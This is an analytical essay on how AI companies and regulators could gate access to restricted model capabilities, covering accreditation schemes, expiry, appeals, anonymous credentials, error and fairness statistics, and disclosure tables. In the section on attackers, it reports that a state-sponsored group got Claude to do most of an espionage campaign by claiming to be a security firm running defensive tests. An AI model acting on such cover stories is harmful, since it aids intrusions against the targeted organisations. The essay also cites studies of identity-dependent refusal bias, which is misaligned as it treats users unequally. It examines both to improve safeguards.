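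These rules took effect in late October 2025 but produced almost nothing for most of their first year. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that coordinators had not yet approved anyone, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026). By then the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications, unless coordinators had extended the deadline or considered the applications incomplete. The law firm Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator rejected one application.

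Platforms can't object until a coordinator has sent them a request, so the delay came from the coordinator, the neutral decision-maker. Weller said coordinators put applicants through several rounds of questions before considering approval, and the Irish regulator is responsible for most of the platforms. Any gatekeeper that lacks staff can cause similar delays. In June 2026 PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned researchers seeking its restricted medical data to expect significant delays because of staffing changes.

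Even if everyone meets the deadlines, an objection followed by mediation could stretch the process to nearly eight months. That may be acceptable for a study of social media, but an AI gate with the same timetable could keep a defender waiting longer than the head start it was supposed to give her. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The data access duty begins four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so researchers cannot use the procedure to request OpenAI's internal data on the risks ChatGPT poses in Europe until about December. Even then, the Act gives them no right to use a restricted model.

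Britain has a simpler scheme for official data that has admitted thousands of researchers. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits people to work with government records stripped of names and other identifiers. Applicants need a degree with a substantial quantitative component or at least three years of quantitative research experience. They must also pass a course on handling data safely and agree to appear on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years, and a panel reviews each project separately.

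The British scheme assesses each person once, mostly on facts that are easy to check, whereas an EU coordinator repeats the vetting for each project and platform. But the British law only permits departments to share records, so a ministry that fears an embarrassing finding can still decline. Platforms in the EU have largely lost that power. A regulator for AI access could borrow from both schemes by accrediting people once and requiring the company to serve them unless it can prove a specific danger.

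### Gates that expire

Licensing boards tend to last because nobody has to justify them again. In 1976 Colorado passed the first sunset law, under which a board closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dozens of states copied the idea, hoping to remove licences that mainly protected incumbents.

Efforts to end occupational licensing have rarely worked. In 2015, Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported only eight cases in 40 years of a state ceasing to license an occupation. One was Alabama's decision to stop licensing barbers, which it reversed in 2013. Practitioners attend the hearings but customers don't, as Friedman and Stigler would have predicted.

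A sunset can also remove a rule that turns out to matter. Colorado let its licensing of funeral directors lapse in the early 1980s. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, and the next year the legislature voted to bring licensing back. Licensing might not have prevented this without regular inspections. But a safeguard against rare disasters will look useless in most years, and a reviewer may wrongly conclude that it isn't needed.

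Some states also hold a sunrise review before they license a new occupation. An agency asks what harm the public has suffered and whether a lighter measure, such as inspections, would be enough. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, examined nearly 500 of these reviews and found that about four-fifths did not recommend a licence. Legislatures can ignore the advice, but a sunrise review has an advantage over a sunset review because no licence holders yet have an investment to protect.

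Congress has removed a waiver that American doctors needed from 2000 to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction. The drug lowers the risk of a fatal overdose. The waiver required eight hours of training and limited how many patients a doctor could treat. Doctors could prescribe the same drug for pain without the waiver, along with more dangerous opioids. In 2021 the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians with up to 30 patients, and the waiver ended in January 2023.

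Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues reported in 2024 that more clinicians prescribed buprenorphine in the year after abolition, but that the number of patients getting it barely changed. An analysis of the 2021 exemption by Payel Roy and colleagues had also found little effect on dispensing. Other barriers remained, including pharmacies that didn't stock the drug, insurers that demanded prior approval, and doctors who didn't want patients with addictions. France let any doctor prescribe buprenorphine from 1995, and its overdose deaths fell by about four-fifths in four years, but it also expanded other treatment during that time.

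An AI company that unlocks a capability should therefore check whether legitimate users come back. Some may have switched to another model or may not know that the rule has changed.

On the expiry date, the lock should lapse for work that open models can nearly match, unless the company shows that the lock still keeps something from attackers. For help with pandemic pathogens, where a mistake would do much more harm, the lock should stay unless a review finds it unnecessary, and the company should publish its reasons for keeping it.

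Individual approvals can expire too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes time-bound access among its security principles for outside evaluators and lists persistent access as a risk. In the EU, each data request must specify when access will end. But a gatekeeper can quietly drop a critic by declining to renew access. The rule against reopening a case without new facts, which might have protected Oppenheimer, could also cover renewals.

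### More than one way to qualify

The British scheme accepts experience in place of a degree, which keeps universities from controlling who may study official data. Oregon has similarly let law graduates qualify without the bar exam since 2024, if they complete 675 hours of supervised legal work and submit a portfolio. But they must find a lawyer willing to supervise them, which is a new obstacle.

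Alternative routes protect applicants from a certifier that raises its prices or excludes a group, but an impostor will choose the route with the weakest checks. The company should therefore compare how much misuse later occurs among people admitted through each route, and fix a weak route before considering whether to close it.

An alternative route may also give applicants much less access. OpenAI now says that individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, although a few have Daybreak Red as an exception. Blue reduces refusals on several older models but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a self-taught bug hunter whose application is approved still faces the same restrictions as the public on those models.

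### Reasons, appeals and published refusals

Rejected borrowers in the United States have long had a right to the specific reasons, under rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender can't just say that the borrower fell short of its qualifying score. These explanations help people find mistakes, which are common. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study of credit reports, about one in five consumers got at least one error corrected after disputing it.

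A security researcher who is refused access may not know whether the cause was a rule, a suspicion or a software fault. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher at a large company reported that Anthropic had verified them immediately, but that OpenAI refused them even though its programme's identity check had succeeded. Support staff reportedly said they had no way to pass the case on. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a bug, but with a written reason the researcher would have known why they were refused.

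Detailed reasons for a refusal can help attackers. If a company tells a ransomware gang which inconsistency made it suspicious, the gang will fix it. But most refusals probably have ordinary causes, such as an unreadable document, an unverified employer or a use outside the programme, and the company can safely name these. Where it suspects deception, it could tell the applicant only that it has a security concern and give the details to an independent reviewer.

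British gun licensing shows how such a reviewer can work. If the police refuse someone a firearm certificate, that person can appeal to the Crown Court, which decides the case afresh instead of asking only whether the police followed procedure. This protects applicants from prejudiced officers, but it can also lead the police to approve doubtful applications because they fear losing an appeal. American courts won't review the merits of a security clearance decision, so the makers of an AI gate who leave out an appeal process shouldn't assume that a court will provide one. A company could commit in its own terms to the active supervision that the dental board was required to have.

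OpenAI recently found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual members of Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would be readmitted. People who may have done nothing wrong therefore lost access because of the company's error and had to prove their eligibility again. OpenAI had good reason to recheck anyone it hadn't properly verified, but it could have reviewed these members first and promised to restore access to everyone who passed the check they should have had originally.

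Reasons and appeals do not reveal a pattern across hundreds of cases. PolicyRisk reports that the US government's Standard Application Process, a common system for requesting confidential federal data, will publish whether each application succeeded and why, apart from information exempt from disclosure. The EU's portal is less open. It publishes a summary of each request that a coordinator sends to a platform, but leaves out applications that the coordinator turns down.

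Publishing refusal figures makes favouritism or prejudice harder to hide. An AI company would need to combine small categories, because a refusal listed under "virology, Ghana" might identify one institute. The figures also omit people who never applied, so a company can improve its approval rate by discouraging weak candidates from applying.

### Proving a qualification without giving a name

Even a fair gatekeeper builds a list of who asked for dangerous capabilities. A government could demand that list, and a company could use it against a critic. With cryptography, a company can check an applicant's qualification without creating the list. This also makes it harder to discriminate by name or nationality, because the company deciding on access sees neither.

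David Chaum published the basic technique, the blind signature, in the early 1980s. A certifier, such as a body that examines penetration testers, holds a private number d and publishes two others, n and e. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping the remainder after division by n, gives back the original number. A tester who has passed the exam invents a random token t and a second random number r, which disguises it. The steps are

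$$b = t\,r^{e} \bmod n, \qquad b^{d} = t^{d}\,r \bmod n, \qquad s = b^{d}\,r^{-1} = t^{d} \bmod n$$

She sends the certifier b, the disguised token. The certifier checks that she passed and returns b raised to the power d. She divides out r and is left with s, a valid signature on a token that the certifier has never seen. She then gives t and s to the AI company, which checks that s raised to the power e equals t. The company learns that the certifier approved the holder, but not who she is. Even if the two compare records, the numbers don't connect the token to her exam. (Working systems sign a scrambled version of t, to prevent forgery.)

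Newer anonymous credentials are reusable. The holder keeps a signed certificate and sends the company a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the certificate is true and reveals nothing else. She could prove, for example, that she holds a current biosafety qualification without disclosing her name, employer or country. Apple devices already use blind-signed tokens to show websites that a visitor is probably not a bot.

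If every request arrives with a fresh token, the company can't see that the same person has asked for 20 individually harmless pieces of a dangerous protocol, and it can't expel her. A fixed pseudonym solves much of this problem. The credential can generate a separate identifier for each company, which stays the same every time she uses that company but can't be linked to her identifiers elsewhere. The company can then log her use and close her account, but it still can't give the police her name, warn her employer or check whether a rival has expelled her.

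A designer can restore some of that by having a separate body hold the real names and release a name only on a court order. Privacy then depends on that body resisting improper requests, and a government that controls it could obtain every name.

Anonymity can also fail for ordinary reasons. If only three people in a country hold a qualification, proving it nearly identifies the holder. A tester's prompts may also name her client. Holders can lend a credential unless it is tied to a device. The certifier still knows whom it examined and can exclude people unfairly.

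These credentials would suit the lower tiers, where pseudonymous researchers would benefit most and a mistake would do less harm. For the riskiest biological tools, a gatekeeper needs to know which laboratory will carry out the work and whom to call if something looks wrong.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms against these rules

In April, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. OpenAI now considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which requires reviewers to decide whose work matters more.

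OpenAI also claims broader power than Anthropic to remove members. Anthropic ties withdrawal to activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's contract with organisations that join its programme lets it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business". Read literally, this would allow OpenAI to suspend a security firm for a commercial reason. Nothing suggests that it has done so, and it would lose little by limiting the clause to safety and security.

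The table covers both companies' cybersecurity programmes. "None stated" means that the published terms and help pages make no such commitment.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that bind the decider | Lists evidence for each tier, but meeting the list doesn't guarantee approval | Lists general factors; approval "is not automatic" |
| Decider with no stake | None; Anthropic decides, jointly with the US government for the top tier | None; OpenAI decides |
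| Deadline | Targets of two days and two weeks for the lower tiers; none for the top tier | None stated |
| Expiry of approval | None stated | None stated, but individuals lose access if their account security or plan no longer qualifies |
| Limits on removal | Requires activity that violates policy, as judged by Anthropic | For organisations, whatever OpenAI thinks necessary to protect its services or business |
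| Several ways to qualify | Yes for testing firms and in-house teams; individuals can reach only the lowest tier | Separate applications for individuals and organisations; individuals can apply only for Blue |
| Written reasons | None promised | Support can't explain the checks behind a failed verification |
| Independent appeal | None stated; applicants may reapply after seven days | None stated; support can't overturn a verification decision |
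| Published refusals | None stated | None stated |
| Proof without identity | No; individuals show photo ID and organisations give business details | No; individuals verify their identity and organisations give business details |

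## Measuring wrongful admissions, wrongful refusals and unequal treatment

A gatekeeper learns about some of its wrongful admissions because attackers who misuse their access may get caught, but it rarely learns about its wrongful refusals because the people it turned away never get to show what they would have done. Anthropic told applicants in an earlier version of its help page that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Outsiders would need evidence beyond the company's own statements to find out how often that happens and to whom.

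### An invented gate with 10,000 applicants

In a made-up example, 10,000 people apply for a restricted model and 10 of them intend harm. The gate stops 90% of those 10 and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend harm | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All applicants | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the people refused are dangerous, and one dangerous person still gets in. This would be an impressive gate by most standards. The percentage is low mainly because attackers are so rare among the applicants. If p is the share of applicants who intend harm, s the share of those whom the gate stops, and f the share of honest applicants it refuses, then

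$$\text{dangerous share of refusals} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.04995} \approx 1.8\%$$

A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against the person refused. If companies shared their refusals, in addition to the expulsion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose, they would circulate the names of about 500 honest people along with those of nine dangerous ones.

### When the refusals are worth it

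Let H be the harm prevented each time the gate stops an attacker, and V the value lost each time it refuses an honest applicant. Compared with admitting everyone, the gate is worth having if 9H is greater than 499.5V. In general terms,

$$\frac{H}{V} > \frac{f\,(1-p)}{s\,p} = \frac{0.04995}{0.0009} \approx 55$$

The gate is better than open access only if the harm from admitting one attacker (H) is more than about 55 times the loss from refusing one honest user (V). It is better than refusing everyone only if H is less than about 9,490 times V, because it lets in one attacker while serving about 9,490 honest users. Help with a pandemic virus might well exceed that upper limit, which is an argument for refusing it to everyone. A scan for well-known software flaws probably falls below the lower limit and should be open.

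The break-even depends heavily on the share of attackers among applicants, which nobody knows. It rises to about 555 if one applicant in 10,000 is an attacker and falls to 5.5 if one in 100 is.

The average number of honest people refused per attacker stopped can also make stricter vetting look more worthwhile than it is. Suppose stricter vetting would catch the tenth attacker but raise wrongful refusals from 5% to 20%. The whole gate would then refuse about 200 honest people for each attacker stopped, which a company might accept. But the extra strictness would refuse about 1,500 more honest people to stop one more attacker.

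H should include only the harm that an attacker could not do with another model. If someone could cause 1,000 units of damage with the restricted model and 960 with a free one, the gate prevents only 40. If V is one unit, H is below the break-even, even though the attacker is very dangerous. As open models approach the restricted model's capability, H shrinks and the case for the gate weakens. The same reasoning applies to V, which is small for a tester who loses an afternoon switching to another company's model, but large for a hospital that may lose its patients' records because it can't find its own security flaws in time.

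The gate also affects people who never apply. Suppose it deters 20 more attackers who would have used an open model. It then stops 29 in total, and the break-even drops to about 17. But if the paperwork and monitoring also deter 1,000 honest users, the break-even rises back to about 52. Neither group would appear in the company's records. The company could survey professionals who chose not to apply, but attackers won't answer a survey, so claims about deterrence are very hard to check.

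### A fairness rule that the gate passes

The honest applicants might fall into two groups, one of 8,000 people and one of 1,990. If the gate refuses 3% of the larger group and 13% of the smaller one, it refuses 240 and 259 people, for the same total as before.

US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to screen hiring procedures for discrimination. They generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the approval rates are 97% and 87%. Since 87 is about 90% of 97, the gate passes the test, even though it refuses honest members of the smaller group more than four times as often as those of the larger group (13% versus 3%).

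The rule works poorly for any gate that approves most applicants. This gate could refuse 22% of the smaller group, more than seven times the rate for the larger group, and still pass. The 1978 guidelines also say that smaller differences can matter if they are statistically and practically significant. With this many applicants, a gap of ten percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

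Ratios of refusal rates can mislead in the other direction. If the gate refused 0.1% of one group and 0.43% of the other, the ratio would be the same, but only about seven more people in the smaller group would lose access. An auditor should also count the extra refusals. In the original example, 199 of the smaller group's 259 refusals would not occur if the gate refused that group at the larger group's rate.

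Even a large gap doesn't prove that reviewers are prejudiced. They might be applying an accreditation rule evenly, but more people in the smaller group might work for new firms without accreditation. The company would then have to show that accreditation predicts good conduct.

### The outcome test and its flaw

The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at what happens after approval. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. An AI company could similarly compare how often approved members of each group misuse their access. A group that rarely misuses it may have faced a stricter standard.

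A well-known flaw of this outcome test is that it compares averages over everyone approved, while bias affects the marginal cases, the people whom reviewers only just approve or refuse. Suppose the reviewers in the example are perfectly fair and refuse anyone whose chance of misusing access is above 1 in 1,000. The larger group has 7,760 approved members, 500 of whom are marginal cases with a 1 in 1,250 chance of misuse. The smaller group has 1,731 approved members, 750 of whom are marginal cases with the same chance of misuse. Everyone else poses no risk. The expected number of attackers is then 0.4 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller, so the smaller group's expected rate of misuse is almost seven times as high. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that reviewers had favoured the smaller group, and the approval rates would wrongly suggest that they had favoured the larger one.

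Economists call this problem infra-marginality. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias on LinkedIn, demonstrates it with an imaginary employer. The average outcomes of the people hired change with the candidates' qualifications, even though the hiring rule stays fair. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice. Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates both the distribution of risk within each group and the standard officials apply to that group.

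*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proposes comparing groups on both approval rates and outcomes after approval. Under a common assumption about how risk is distributed, at least one of the two comparisons must be right. So if reviewers refuse a group more often and its approved members also misuse access less often, an auditor has good evidence that reviewers hold the group to a stricter standard.

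None of these methods will help much with an AI gate, because misuse is so rare. If one attacker gets in, one group has a misuse rate of zero and the other has a rate based on a single person. If the smaller group misused access at twice the larger group's rate, an auditor would need about 80 attackers among the approved users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one attacker per 10,000 applications, that would take about 800,000 applications, and the company would have to catch every attacker. The company could instead count minor policy violations, which are more common, but it would find more of them in any group it monitored more closely.

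### Tests that don't depend on misuse

Paired applications are the most direct substitute. Researchers have long sent employers matching CVs under different names to see who gets an interview. An auditor could give reviewers two files with the same experience and stated purpose, one from an institute in Ghana and the other from one in Maryland. If reviewers' treatment of equally strong files differed as much as in the example (3% versus 13%), about 120 pairs would usually be enough to detect the difference.

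Outsiders can't easily test reviewers with made-up applications on their own, because applicants must show genuine identity documents and faking them would be fraud. The company would need to let an auditor insert test files after the identity check, without telling the reviewers. Even then, the test would miss bias in the identity check and unfairness in the criteria.

A second substitute is the share of refusals that a company reverses on appeal. If a third of appeals from one group succeed and a tenth from the other, the original reviewers were probably too hard on the first group. But a group that appeals only when its case is very strong will win more often, even if the original reviewers were fair. A company can avoid this bias by having a second reviewer look at a random sample of all refusals without seeing the first decision. Where no appeal exists, as in Anthropic's programme, a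 company could count how often applicants succeed when they reapply with the same evidence.

Decision times are the easiest to study because every completed application produces one. A gatekeeper that is reluctant to refuse a group may ask it for more documents or leave its files until last. These delays may not show up in the median, so an auditor should also look at the slowest tenth of cases and at applicants who gave up. Longer waits may have an innocent cause, such as a business registry that is slow to reply, but the gatekeeper can then look for a faster way to check.

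### Attackers who posed as security professionals

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes another case, in which an attacker presented intrusions to AI agents as an authorised red-team exercise.

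The 2025 group deceived a model rather than a reviewer, because Anthropic's verification programme didn't exist until the following April. The group's success is a good reason to check credentials outside the conversation, and reviewers can learn from it which cover story to expect.

Between late September and early October 2026, someone stole data from several South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to servers where the attacker had left folders open, with AI chat histories inside. In one session, the user asked Claude to create a security researcher's CV, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, adds that the request listed the results of the campaign.

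Nobody has reported that the attacker sent the CV to an access programme, and it may have been meant for an employer. It's also unclear whom the CV describes. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, notes that the age in it didn't match a date of birth given earlier, and that CrowdStrike couldn't firmly link the details to the attacker.

A home-made CV would probably fail Anthropic's test, which requires evidence that the company can check at the source. Malicious applicants with genuine experience are harder to screen out. *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), attributes an AI-assisted campaign involving 90 organisations and 8.2 million records to one former penetration tester. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes North Korean workers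 who take genuine remote jobs under false names. An employer that unknowingly hires an impostor will vouch for that person in good faith.

The Korean case also shows why H should exclude harm that other models make possible. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the attacker found flaws and broke into services mainly with ARTEX, a free Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran primarily on a DeepSeek model. The attacker used models from Zhipu AI and xAI in other sessions. Refusing this person access to Claude might have prevented very little. Avis argues that an identity register wouldn't have helped find the attacker either, because the open folders were enough. That is fair for this case, but investigators can't count on other attackers being so careless.

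These cases can't supply an error rate. Anthropic has also analysed a much larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but all of those bans came before the verification programme started, so they can't be used to estimate how many attackers get through it. An AI company could get a better measure by adapting the MIT test of DNA suppliers, letting an outside team submit false applications and publishing the share that its reviewers caught.

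### Errors in identity checks

Software that compares an applicant's selfie with a photo ID can make either error in the worked example. It may accept an impostor who resembles the photo, or reject the ID's real owner.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how often 189 face recognition algorithms matched photos of different people (false matches) or failed to match photos of the same person (false rejections). When comparing two photos, many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia didn't show this gap for Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matters. False rejection rates varied less. Algorithms have improved since then, so the figures show that such gaps can occur but may not reflect their current size.

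In 2024, Kaniz Fatima and colleagues tested five complete commercial services that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 participants. Two services treated all demographic groups alike, within the study's margin of error. Another wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants.

One of the two products that treated groups equally still wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, twice the rate for the whole gate in the invented example. If a company used this product and offered no other way to prove identity, the identity check alone would do more harm than all its other refusals. Applicants who fail the automatic check should be able to try again or show the document to a person, and the company should record how often each group needs to.

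### Models that react to who is asking

Approval doesn't end the risk of unequal treatment, because the model can still refuse an approved user. Several studies have tested whether refusals depend on the identity in a prompt.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of imaginary users along with questions on political topics. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused users with conservative profiles 1.6 times as often as those with liberal ones, whatever the topic. In the two Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with ideology and race, and by 2 to 6 points with gender, age and education.

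*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared how often models refused requests for jokes about particular groups when the speaker's identity was stated and when it was not. Models refused about 15 percentage points less often when the speaker was blind or a janitor. Claude refused 20 points more often when a straight speaker wanted a joke about bisexual people, and DeepSeek refused 16 points more often when a white speaker wanted one about Hispanic people. Considering who is asking is much harder to defend when the request is to analyse malware than when it is for a joke, where some readers will think it reasonable.

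Other results suggest that identity often matters less than the model and the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) told models to adopt a persona rather than telling them about the user. Mistaken refusals averaged 14.7% when the models judged whether text was offensive and 1.4% when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. On the offensiveness task, the rate ranged from 0% to 87% across models. More capable models reacted less to the persona, so the Llama results may not carry over to the restricted models. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how refusals vary with the group that a harmful prompt targets. It found more refusals for prompts about Jews and Muslims than for prompts about Christians, but this does not show how models treat Jewish or Muslim users.

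None of these studies tested exploit development or virology. Someone could easily do so by asking a model the same legitimate security question many times and changing only the user's stated name, country or employer. The answers shouldn't vary with nationality, and only a status that the company has verified should unlock additional help. Merely claiming to be a penetration tester shouldn't make the answers much more permissive, since the attackers of 2025 made the same kind of claim.

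Researchers can run this test on the public model without the company's help, which paired applications require. To test the restricted tiers, they would need approved accounts.

### What a company would have to publish

Most public accounts of Anthropic's programme come from people who got in, such as the researcher at AppSec Santa. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a security vendor's admission and surveyed how the industry uses the access. Firms that Anthropic refused have little reason to publicise the refusal. The table lists what outsiders would need instead. As before, "none stated" refers to the companies' published terms and help pages.

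| Figure | What it would allow outsiders to test | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Applications started, completed, approved, refused and abandoned, by tier | Overall refusal rate | OpenAI: 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, without the number of applicants |
| The same counts by country, type of applicant and volunteered personal details | Four-fifths rule, refusal ratios and extra refusals | None stated |
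| Actual decision times, including the slowest tenth | Unequal delay | Anthropic: targets for most reviews, and a warning that Red Team decisions take longer |
| Results of second reviews and repeat applications | Wrongful refusals | Anthropic: an acknowledgement that they happen |
| Confirmed misuse by approved members, by tier and type of evidence | Wrongful admissions, and eventually the outcome test | Anthropic: case studies and banned accounts from its wider user base |
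| Share of planted false applications caught | How many attackers the gate stops | None stated |
| Failed identity checks by group, before and after a human review | Bias in verification | None stated |

The case studies are useful for learning how attackers behave. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber attacks and biological misuse. But a company chooses which cases to describe, so case studies can't replace a count.

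Anthropic already publishes a much fuller record of its search for software flaws. On 2 November 2026, its dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 629. These figures show where cases pile up, and the outside review provides an error rate that doesn't depend on Anthropic's judgement. An access programme could report its applications stage by stage in the same way and have outside reviewers check a sample of its decisions.

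The dashboard also includes a ledger of hashes, short codes calculated from the details of each finding. Anthropic can keep a flaw secret until someone repairs it, then publish the details, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the details haven't changed. A company could likewise hash the evidence, the reviewer's reason and the result of each admission decision, and publish the hash the same day. An auditor given confidential access to the files could later check that nobody had rewritten a reason or removed an awkward refusal, and applicants' names would stay private.
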